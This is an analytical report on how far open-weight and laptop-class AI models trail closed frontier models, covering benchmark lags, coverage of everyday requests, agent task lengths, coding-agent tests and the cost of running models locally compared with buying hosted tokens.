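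Epoch AI's estimates of the lag rose from three months to four, too small a change to mean much. The AI Security Institute found more clearly that open models had narrowed the gap in hacking, where they had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. It also warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The longer lag that Epoch AI estimated for GLM-5.3 is consistent with that warning, although the two organizations use different tests.

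On public tests of general ability, the best open models seem to have stayed between about two and six months behind the best closed ones since R1, with no steady trend. The lag falls when a strong open model comes out and rises when a closed lab finds something new. That pattern fits the cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe, but gives little support to their view that each catch-up takes half as long as the last.

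The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in days stays constant. Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's level 84 days before Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's, and Ergo and Kimi score 14 points apart. Kimi is only 93 days behind, but it scores 31 points below Fable 5.2. On this index, a lead of about three months corresponded to more than twice as many points in the autumn of 2026 as in the summer. This is limited evidence, because it covers only two intervals and models arrive in jumps. If closed models keep improving faster, customers will have more reason to pay for the newest one, even if open models follow as quickly as before.

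### The best laptop-class models

Small open models trail the closed frontier by longer than large ones do because they have far fewer parameters. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. A 32 GB laptop has about as much memory as that card, so it can hold the same models, but it runs them more slowly.

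Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of these models, on 29 July 2025. The table shows the first closed model in Epoch AI's data to reach the Qwen model's score on each of four measures. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and LMArena ratings come from people who choose between answers from two anonymous models.

| Measure | Qwen3-30B-A3B | First closed model to reach it | Lag |
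|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71% | o1, December 2024 (75%) | 7.8 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 81% | o1, December 2024 (84%) | 7.8 months |
| LMArena rating | 1,382 | o1, December 2024 (1,398) | 7.8 months |
| Intelligence Index (2025 version) | 53 | o3-mini, January 2025 (55) | 5.9 months |

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

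The next generation did not shorten the lag. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter model, came out on 25 February 2026 with an ECI of 144.9. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed that level in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's error range for the model is 141 to 151, and the matching closed model could date from any time between the start of 2025 and late that year. On the Intelligence Index in April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B, the best model with fewer than 32 billion parameters, a score of 42. The best open model of any size scored 51 and the closed leaders scored 57.

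A small model falls behind quickly if nobody improves it. When Qwen 3.5 Flash came out, the best closed model in Epoch AI's data scored about 12 points higher. The highest score has since risen to 173, which is 29 points above Qwen 3.5 Flash, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*.

Small models then improved sharply in the summer. On 17 August, Willison (2026) called Alibaba's new 27-billion-parameter model "truly astonishing" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Its score tied with that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model that OpenAI had released weeks earlier, and was one point below that of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

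The lag was longer than the few weeks that the tie with Luna suggests, because Luna is OpenAI's cheapest model and larger closed models had reached the same level earlier. In yaroslavvb's analysis, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026, and the weaker April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February. Qwen 3.8 27B fell between those two open models, so the first closed model at its level probably came out between those dates. That puts the lag in mid-August at five to six months, about the shortest estimate for any laptop-class model.

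Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on 4 December. 凤凰网 reports that it scored 25 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, five points above Qwen 3.8 27B and more than any other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Scores are much lower than in August because Artificial Analysis had again moved to harder tests. GPT-6 Luna, the successor to the model that Qwen 3.8 had tied, scored 28. Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max scored 43 and did not lead the index, so Qwen4-35B-A3B is at least 18 points behind the best closed model.

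As of 4 December, Qwen4-35B-A3B probably trailed closed models by about six to nine and a half months, assuming that models keep the same order from one version of the index to the next. Closed models reached the level of the weaker Qwen 3.8 in mid-February 2026, so they can't have matched Qwen4 before then. They had probably matched it by 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 came out. In September, Fable 5 scored 14 points more than the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been one point ahead of Qwen 3.8, and Qwen4's five-point gain is unlikely to have closed that gap.

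Four estimates over sixteen months have put laptop-class models between five months and a year behind closed ones. Like the estimates for larger models, they show no clear trend. The lag is shorter on a 128 GB laptop, which can run the stronger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

The lag also depends heavily on the task. In results Alibaba published, Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 61.8 to 58.7 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, but lost 16.1 to 27.1 on FrontierCode, another software engineering test. It won 47.4 to 34.8 on a test of professional health questions.

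Index scores also show small models at their best. Artificial Analysis ran Qwen4-35B-A3B at "xhigh", its highest reasoning setting. A model run with less reasoning to save time, or in a 3-bit version to save memory, probably trails closed models by more than its score suggests.

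## How much everyday work a laptop model can do

A laptop model that trails the best closed ones by six to nine and a half months can still answer most single questions about as well as a closed model. On long jobs, such as changing a large program, it often fails unless somebody checks its work along the way. One long job can bring a lab as much money as a hundred or more single questions, so a laptop model may handle a large share of requests while putting a much smaller share of revenue at risk.

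### A million requests

The largest study of the question is *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025), from Stanford University and the hosting company Together AI. The researchers collected just over a million requests. Half were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The remainder were 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic knowledge and 26,500 at graduate level. The team tested more than 20 open models with at most 20 billion active parameters on these requests, and measured speed and power use on eight local and data-centre chips.

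Coverage is the share of requests that a model answers well enough. For questions with a known answer, the model had to answer correctly. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so a judge model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. The table shows some of the results, and its last column averages the four sets equally. The memory figures cover only the model weights.

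| Model | Memory at about 4 bits | Chat prompts | Reasoning questions | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 50.2% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 GB | 77.3% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 GB | 76.1% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | 89.2% | 65.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | – | 81.9% | 82.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | – | 89.5% | 77.9% | 80.3% |

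In the main results, gpt-oss-120b, the best single local model, handled 71.4% of requests. That share rose to 88.7% when the researchers picked the best local model for each request. It exceeded 93% in creative fields and fell to 60% in architecture and engineering. Local models failed about 95% of the hardest reasoning questions, which made up a sixth of the reasoning set.

### Why 88.7% is too high

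Nobody can get 88.7% coverage from a laptop today, because the researchers chose the best model for each request after seeing which ones had succeeded, which users can't know in advance. Trying many models also makes it more likely that one succeeds by luck. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right nearly nine times in ten. Real models don't guess at random, so luck explains only part of the gain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute their local models' combined lead over closed models on reasoning tests to this selection effect.

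The paper also gives two figures for the share of reasoning questions that at least one local model solved, 88.3% in the main results and 63.0% in an appendix table. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall coverage from 88.7% to about 83%.

A single model is the fairer test of what a laptop can do. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 GB before any working memory, so in practice it needs a 128 GB machine. gpt-oss-20b, which just fits on a 16 GB laptop, scored within about five points of it on this test, so the extra memory helped surprisingly little.

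The chat scores are the least reliable. gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-5 on them, 89.2% to 81.9%, which is hard to believe. The judge may have rewarded a style of writing, or most of the prompts may have been too easy to separate good models from better ones. Nearly half of the prompts concerned arts, design, entertainment and media.

Some of the study's choices lower the figure instead. It gives 12,000 multiple-choice questions the same total weight as 500,000 real prompts. Weighting every request equally would raise gpt-oss-120b's coverage to about 76%. The models also date from October 2025 or earlier, and laptop-class models have improved a lot since then.

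Coverage also counts questions that no model can answer, and a lab earns nothing extra from those. A customer has reason to pay for a closed model only where it succeeds and the local one fails. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.3% and gpt-oss-120b 72.0%, so Gemini succeeded where gpt-oss-120b failed on at least 8% and at most 28% of requests. The closed model's advantage on single questions is fairly small.

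### Accuracy per watt

A laptop has limited power as well as limited memory, so the study also compared models and chips by

accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

The table shows the best local model and chip of each year. The power figures follow from the two columns before them.

| Year | Model and chip | Coverage | Accuracy per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
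| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years because coverage grew 3.1-fold and power fell by a factor of 1.7. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit the coverage gain to models and the power reduction to chips, but the two effects are hard to separate because the 2025 machine's 128 GB of memory could hold a model too large for the 24 GB card from 2023. None of the three machines was a laptop, although Apple also sells the M4 Max in laptops.

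Data-centre chips were still more efficient. Running the same models, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max. That figure understates the difference because a slower chip draws power for longer. With one request at a time, the B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule. Data centres usually process many requests together. With 64 at once, the B200 delivered about 30 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max when both ran gpt-oss-120b.

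Local models can still save energy if they replace much larger ones. In a simulated day of 80.2 million requests, each request went either to a small model on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. With perfect choices, small models took 80.7% of the requests, which cut energy use by 80%, computing by 77% and cost by 74% compared with sending everything to the large model. When 80% of the choices were right, the savings were 59 to 64%.

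Most of the savings came from using smaller models, so a lab could get much of the benefit by running small models in its own data centre. The simulation also assumes that the large model answers whenever the router makes a mistake. A real router would sometimes leave a hard question with a small model, and the user would get a wrong answer.

### What happens when a task has many steps

The million requests each asked for a single reply. In an appendix, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested models on 245 longer tasks, in which the model works as an agent that uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. On an M4 Max with 128 GB of memory, gpt-oss-120b completed 28.2% of the 80 tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. MiniMax-M2.5, the best model they ran on that machine, completed 37.5% of those tasks and 14.2% of the other 165, which were general assistant tasks.

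The authors conclude that their findings on efficiency carry over to agents, based on a test so small that they call it a sanity check. The same models scored only about two points higher on a server with eight data-centre chips than on the M4 Max, though the M4 Max took about eleven times as long. Coverage was much lower for agents, as gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 28% of the terminal tasks, compared with 71% of the single requests. The team ran no closed model, so the results don't show how many of the failed tasks a lab's model could have done.

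Long tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job, then

chance of finishing n steps = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step job, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance. The first model has an even chance of finishing a job of about 14 steps, and the second a job of about 69 steps. Two models that score almost the same on single questions can therefore differ fivefold in the length of job they can handle.

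This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its own mistakes. If the 95% model caught and fixed half its errors, for example by running tests on its code, its chance of finishing 20 steps would rise to 60%. A person could also check the work every five steps and have the model redo any stretch that went wrong. The model would then need about 26 steps on average to get 20 good ones, compared with about 56 if it started again from the beginning after each failed job.

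The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't, and a model that keeps making the same mistake doesn't gain much from more attempts. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested open models, including some small enough for consumer hardware, on preparing research data in the programming language R. The researchers had to make the models' choices more random than is usual for coding, because otherwise an agent would often stay stuck on its first bug.

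### How long a task open and closed models can finish

The research organization METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

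Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It estimated that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and concluded that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio is consistent with the closed models' doubling time, since 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) is 1.74. If the two doubling times were swapped, the ratio would be 2.19.

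If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is weak because the trend for open models rests on few measurements. METR's log, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The latest closed models are also hard to measure. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

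Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model in Mozilla's comparison, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it failed half the tasks of that length. An open model with a horizon 1.74 times shorter would fail half the tasks of about seven hours, yet Mozilla concludes that either an open or a closed model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours. METR says its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

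These figures describe the best open models of any size. If laptop models trail closed models by six to nine and a half months, and the length of tasks closed models can complete keeps doubling every 5.5 months, laptop models should manage tasks between a third and a half as long. This estimate may be too high, because the lag was measured mostly on tests with shorter tasks.

METR's results also show that a model's failures cluster on particular tasks. Among tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks a model reliably completes can get much more out of it than one would expect from its average score.

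### Small models as coding agents

Coding is the best-tested kind of agent work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks done by typing commands, models trained specially for such work scored 10.9% with 8 billion parameters and 23.0% with 14 billion, according to *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026). The far larger Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on version 2.1, half a point behind OpenAI's Sol. The small models were older, but the gap between small and large models is far wider here than on single questions.

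Newer laptop-class models do much better. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, which takes about 13.5 GB at 4 bits, on a lighter set of terminal tasks. The model could use only 32,000 tokens of text at a time, roughly what a modest laptop can hold. It completed 67.0% of the tasks when the software summarized earlier work to save space, and 73.7% with the paper's own method for managing the text. Better software around a model can improve results almost as much as a new version of the model.

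Laptop models are also weaker at following instructions. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely coding agents followed written guidance for each task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0, while Qwen3-Coder-Next scored between 57 and 60. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion total parameters (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026), so it fits on a 64 GB laptop at 4 bits. The far larger Kimi K2.6 scored in the same range as Qwen3-Coder-Next, so size alone doesn't explain the gap with Opus.

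Developers have started building small models for this market. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes two models, with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, for coding tools on consumer hardware. It reports that both outperform similarly sized models by wide margins on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

The most careful test on an ordinary laptop comes from Jain (2026), an independent researcher. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 gave programming tasks to a small open model, inspected the code and applied it if it was acceptable. Hidden checks then tested whether the program worked. In the first study, a compressed Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B passed 12 of 15 tasks in one arrangement and 14 of 15 in another, while Opus alone passed all 15.

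The second study used 15 new tasks, with three attempts at each, and ran the small models at 4 bits on a 32 GB MacBook with an M1 Pro chip. Opus working alone passed all 45 attempts. With Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 as the worker, 12 of 45 passed, and with Qwen3-Coder none did. Jain replaced 16 sessions that ran into a subscription limit; counting those as failures would give 37 passes for Opus and 8 for Nemotron.

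Some of the small models' failures were due to formatting. Jain's system rejected 36 pieces of code only because the worker had removed the underscores at the start of some parameter names. When Jain later ran those 36 through the hidden checks, 19 passed. A more forgiving system would have scored the small models higher, but renaming things that other code relies on also breaks real software.

These results count against the idea that small models will work as cheap helpers for closed ones, at least for now. In both studies, Opus tokens cost less per successful task when Opus worked alone than when it supervised a weaker model, because supervision also takes tokens. The evidence is thin, since the tasks were small and in one programming language, and the records are private, so nobody else can check them.

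Long waits are also a problem. In Jain's logs, the first token typically took 69 seconds when the model had to read a long prompt from scratch and 2.8 seconds when it could reuse most of its cache. An agent that loses its cache every few steps would be very slow even if it made no mistakes.

### What users report

People who try laptop models on their own work tend to like them for small jobs. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, ran two Qwen models at 8-bit precision on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory. The 27-billion-parameter model built a working hexagonal minesweeper game from a single prompt. It also built a web page for a candle shop, which Migdał called unremarkable by frontier standards but practical. The mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was at least three times as fast, at 85 to 105 tokens a second, but did not follow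 an instruction about how to package the game.

The gap between laptop and frontier models widens as the job gets larger. In *Opus and Qwen do a Sokoban* (November 2026), Rašić asked Claude Opus 5.5 and a 4-bit Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a 128 GB machine to write the puzzle game Sokoban. GPT-6 Astra graded the results on 30 points and gave Opus 77% and Qwen 70%. Opus took about 4 minutes and Qwen about 31, mostly because Qwen first wrote some 50,000 tokens of reasoning. A one-line request for Sokoban is an easy test, since the game is simple and many versions of it are online. Qwen also spent hours on a strategy game and produced "an unusable mess".

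Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, reports on longer use in a small software company. Ellis found the local models valuable but still does not trust them to work unsupervised, because they sometimes repeat themselves endlessly or make things up. Both faults were worst in versions compressed to fit consumer graphics cards. Ellis used a workstation card, so a laptop user would probably see these faults more often.

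In *My local model setup on an M4 Pro Mac mini*, Lewis (2026) runs a 4-bit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a 48 GB desktop and uses it for "the 80% of requests" that don't need a frontier model. Lewis didn't measure this share, but it is close to the coverage that Saad-Falcon and colleagues found. Both figures are shares of requests, so they don't measure how much the remaining requests are worth.

These testers are enthusiasts who know how to work around a model's faults, and most own machines that few other people have. In *Going Deeply into the Weeds & Standing Up a New Local LLM* (2026), for example, the economist Brad DeLong compares four local models on a top-specification M5 Max MacBook Pro. Such reports are better evidence of what a laptop model can do than of what most people would get from one.

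### Share of requests and share of spending

A single long job can use more tokens than a thousand chats. In *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), recent frontier models used an average of 3.0 million tokens per task to fix or improve software for graphics chips. About 99% of those were input, because the agent reread its growing record of files, error messages and test results at every step.

At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, such a task costs about $15.70, about the same as 700 short questions at a little over 2 cents each. Labs commonly charge less for input they have cached. With a 90% discount on all the input, the task would cost $2.24, still about the same as 100 short questions.

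Suppose 90 of every 100 requests are questions and 10 are coding tasks at the discounted price. A laptop model that answered every question and did none of the coding would cover 90% of the requests but 8% of the spending. The coding tasks in this example are probably larger than most, so the real gap between the two percentages may be smaller.

The available evidence on AI spending is consistent with this. Mozilla estimates that open models handle roughly a third of AI use and earn 4% of the revenue, so closed models earn about twelve times as much per unit of use. Cloutier and colleagues note that Anthropic's revenue took off with coding agents.

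Closed models also lead in other professional work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 92 Elo points above Kimi K3 on an expert-graded test of such work. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work to K3's about 63% of the time. A laptop model would presumably lose to Fable more often than K3 does.

Counting tokens instead of requests doesn't solve the problem, because the two measures can give opposite results. In July 2026, Business Standard (2026) reported that closed models still dominated everyday chatbot requests, and warned that token volume doesn't measure popularity with users. Yet on OpenRouter, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August. These rankings count cheap and expensive tokens equally, so neither measure shows how spending is divided among models.

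Flat-fee subscriptions further complicate the calculation. Lewis used to regularly reach the limits of two $200-a-month subscriptions. A subscriber who moves easy requests to a laptop but keeps the plan pays the lab the same amount and costs it less to serve. The lab loses revenue only if the subscriber switches to a cheaper plan or cancels. Rašić decided to keep paying for Claude after seeing a local model come within seven points of Opus.

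## What running a model at home costs compared with buying tokens

A laptop model can handle many easy requests, but it saves money only if the tokens it replaces would have cost more than the machine. A $2,000 memory upgrade can pay for itself in about two months of heavy use if it replaces tokens from the most expensive closed models, but it would take longer than a laptop lasts if it replaces tokens from the cheapest models in data centres.

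### The break-even sum

The time a machine takes to pay for itself is

break-even days = hardware cost ÷ (tokens per day × price per token − electricity per day)

Suppose someone spends $2,000 on extra laptop memory and runs a model at 30 tokens a second for 8 hours a day, producing 864,000 tokens daily. If the laptop draws 60 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 7 cents a day. Buying the same output at $15 per million tokens would cost $12.96 a day, so the upgrade would pay for itself in about 155 days. At $0.30 per million, the output would cost 26 cents a day, and the upgrade would take about 21 years to pay off even if electricity were free.

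Current prices cover an even wider range. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), the same as OpenAI's best model (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%*, 2026), and OpenAI's mid-priced model costs $10 (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). OpenAI's cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, costs 50 cents (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). For hosted open models, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison collected prices in late May (*The Reasoning Tax*, 2026). The table uses these prices in the calculation and includes electricity.

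| Model the laptop would replace | Price per million output tokens | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $40.00 | 58 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20.00 | 116 days |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10.00 | 233 days |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted | $3.60 | 1.8 years |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 15 years |
| Gemma 4 26B, hosted | $0.30 | 29 years |

The table counts only output tokens, so it understates the savings on agent work, where most tokens are input. The coding task in the earlier example used 3 million tokens, 99% of them input. With all the input cached, GPT-6.2 Sol would cost 30 cents for input and 30 cents for output. Counting the input therefore doubles the bill and halves the break-even time to about 117 days. This assumes that the laptop reuses its own cache just as well and finishes the task, though laptop models often fail to finish such tasks.

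The calculation also assumes that token prices stay the same for years. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half or less of what their predecessors cost. If prices halved every year, a laptop's total savings could never exceed twice its first-year savings, so an upgrade that didn't save at least half its cost in the first year would never pay for itself. In the example, the laptop would have to replace a model that costs at least about $3.20 per million tokens.

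### The laptop's real competitor

The top rows of the table compare products of very different quality. A laptop model cannot replace Claude Fable 5.2 on long, difficult jobs, so a fair comparison needs a model of similar ability. One option is the same open model run in a data centre. For example, Google's Gemma 4 26B fits on a 24 GB Mac, and a hosting company would sell its output for 30 cents per million tokens. Another option is GPT-6 Luna, which scores slightly above Qwen4-35B-A3B on the Intelligence Index.

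Some companies pay frontier prices for easy work. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes an AI app builder, told Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that they are "chartering a jet to cross the street". Moving that work to laptops could save such a company a lot, but buying cheaper tokens could save nearly as much. Generating 864,000 output tokens costs $34.56 on Fable 5.2, 43 cents on Luna, and 7 cents in electricity on a laptop. Switching to Luna therefore saves 99% as much as switching to a laptop, before counting the price of any hardware the company would have to buy.

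Developers seem to be choosing to buy open-model tokens from data centres. Gillin cites figures from the software company Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many AI providers. Open-weight models' share of its token traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Those developers were buying tokens, so hosted open models can grow very quickly without anyone running a model at home.

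Most individuals also use far fewer than 864,000 tokens a day. Suppose someone asks 30 questions a day, each with a 2,000-token prompt, 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. This would cost about $32 a year with Luna and about $2,600 with Fable 5.2. Including the cost of electricity, the $2,000 upgrade would pay for itself in nine months compared with Fable, but would take about 73 years compared with Luna.

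Someone who pays a flat subscription would recover the cost of the upgrade in ten months by cancelling one of the $200-a-month plans whose limits Lewis used to reach, or in more than eight years by cancelling a $20-a-month plan.

### Why data centres produce cheaper tokens

Hosts can sell tokens this cheaply mainly because they process many customers' requests at once, which is called batching. If 64 people are waiting for answers, the chip can read the active weights from memory once and use them to calculate the next token of all 64 answers. Reading the weights is usually the slow part. The arithmetic grows with the number of requests, but data-centre chips have plenty of spare capacity for it.

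*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of serving more users at once on one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As the number of users rose from 5 to 200, the speed each user received fell from about 67 tokens a second to about 23, but the chip's total output rose from about 340 tokens a second to 4,600, nearly fourteen times as much for the same rent.

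Batching has limits, because each request needs its own cache and the chip eventually runs out of memory or computing capacity. In the same tests, the typical wait for the first token was 0.09 seconds with 200 users and 12 seconds with 500. Long prompts also reduce the benefit. Knoop and Holtmann got 6,894 tokens a second from an RTX 5090 gaming card serving 128 short requests, but only 411 when it served eight requests with 8,000-token prompts.

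A laptop can also batch requests, but one person rarely has 64 questions waiting. An agent that starts several sub-tasks at once gets some of the benefit if the laptop has enough memory for all their caches.

Hosts also keep their chips busier. The person with 30 questions a day needs 165,000 output tokens. A laptop writing 30 tokens a second produces them in an hour and a half, and the model sits idle for the other 94% of the day. A host can sell capacity in its quiet hours to customers in other time zones or to companies with work that can wait until night.

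Together, the two advantages make a large difference in cost. Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, estimate that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has a total cost of $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. The server produced 94,000 tokens a second when running Gemma 4 26B, which comes to 6.7 cents per million tokens if it runs continuously. At 10% use, each token would cost ten times as much. The $2,000 laptop upgrade, generating tokens 8 hours a day for five years, costs $1.27 per million tokens plus 8 cents for electricity, about twenty times as much as the server running continuously. Data-centre chips also use less energy per answer, but electricity is a small part of this difference.

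### Hardware the owner already has

Someone who already owns a suitable machine pays only for electricity. The example laptop takes a little over 9 hours to write a million tokens, which costs 8 cents. That is less than any price in the table, so the owner saves money from the first day. But the saving is small. The person with 30 questions a day would pay about $5 a year for electricity instead of $32 for Luna.

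Electricity prices alone are unlikely to reverse this result. Knoop and Holtmann report that businesses in Germany and Italy pay about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a million tokens on the laptop would cost 22 cents, still less than hosted Gemma costs.

Even in this comparison, a slow machine that draws a lot of power can cost more than buying tokens. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) measured 14 tokens a second on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer with an M3 Ultra chip. One monitoring tool showed the graphics processor drawing 64 watts and the main processor 6, while another showed the whole system reaching 291 watts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would cost 21 cents at the lower reading and 87 cents at the higher. The higher figure is more than Luna charges.

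Thompson's point that the cheapest tokens may not give the cheapest answers also applies at home. On the same Mac, the older Qwen3.6 27B ran at 28.6 tokens a second, twice as fast as Qwen3.8, but wrote two to three times as many tokens for each answer. In one comparison, Qwen3.6 took 72 seconds and Qwen3.8 took 67.

Idle machines suit background work best, because nobody is waiting for the result. The TerminalBytes test describes using Qwen3.8 to summarize news feeds into a morning digest and to rename and file scanned documents. Such jobs could run overnight on a 32 GB laptop.

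### Why four cost studies disagree

Published estimates of the break-even time range from one day to never. The one-day estimate comes from Knoop and Holtmann, who compared a $500 gaming card generating 30 million tokens a day with buying the same tokens from Claude Opus 4.5. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculate that small models pay for themselves within three months. The estimate of never comes from Olympio and colleagues. The table shows what each team assumed.

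| Study | Machine | Tokens per month | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, small models | Owned RTX 5090, $2,000 | 95–127 million | Five closed models, including GPT-5 | Pays off in 0.3–3 months |
| Knoop and Holtmann, high use | Owned RTX 5090, $2,000 | 900 million | GPT-5 nano | Pays off in 292 days |
| Knoop and Holtmann, low use | Owned RTX 5090, $2,000 | 30 million | GPT-5 nano | Pays off in 24 years |
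| Wani and colleagues | Owned server with eight B300 chips | 85–247 billion | Hosted open models | 2–26 times cheaper than buying tokens |
| Olympio and colleagues | Rented A100, $2,241 a month | 288 million | Tokens at $0.15–0.60 per million | One machine never pays off |

The payback time depends most on the token price each team uses for comparison. Pan and colleagues compare only with closed models, which cost up to $75 per million output tokens at the time. They calculate that an RTX 5090 running Qwen3-30B would pay for itself in 2.5 months compared with GPT-5. If a similar open model were available from a host at 30 cents per million tokens, the same card producing the same 114 million tokens a month would take nearly nine years to pay for itself.

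The 2-to-26-fold range in Wani and colleagues' results mostly reflects differences in what hosts charge. Their server produced a million tokens for about 18 cents with Qwen3.6-27B and 20 cents with the older Qwen3-32B. Hosts charged $3.60 and $0.52 for the same number of tokens, so owning the server looks 20 times cheaper for the newer model and less than 3 times cheaper for the older one. Wani and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink for newer models of this type as their prices settle.

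The studies also make very different assumptions about how heavily the hardware is used. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to companies that need fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and say these companies could break even within three months. But their formula assumes that the card runs at full speed throughout working hours and that the company would otherwise have bought every token it generates. A company that needed only 10 million tokens a month would take about 29 months, rather than 2.5, to break even with Qwen3-30B against GPT-5.

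Knoop and Holtmann describe 30 million tokens a day as moderate use for a small team or department. That is 900 million a month, 18 times the minimum that Pan and colleagues consider large for a company. At 1 million tokens a day, which is closer to what a few heavy users might need, the card saves $83 a year.

Wani and colleagues assume that the server runs nonstop, and they warn that buying tokens may be better for companies with irregular demand. Based on their figures, the server would have to run at about 22% of capacity, or 1.8 billion tokens a day, to match the 30-cent price of hosted Gemma 4 26B. It would have to run at about half its capacity to match the 37-cent price of hosted Gemma 4 31B, which is a slower model.

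Olympio and colleagues reach the opposite result partly because they assume the hardware is rented. Microsoft charges $3.07 an hour for a computer with one A100, and they assume that a company pays for every hour of the month. Pan and colleagues put the price of the chip alone at $15,000, about seven months' rent, though a buyer would also need the rest of the computer.

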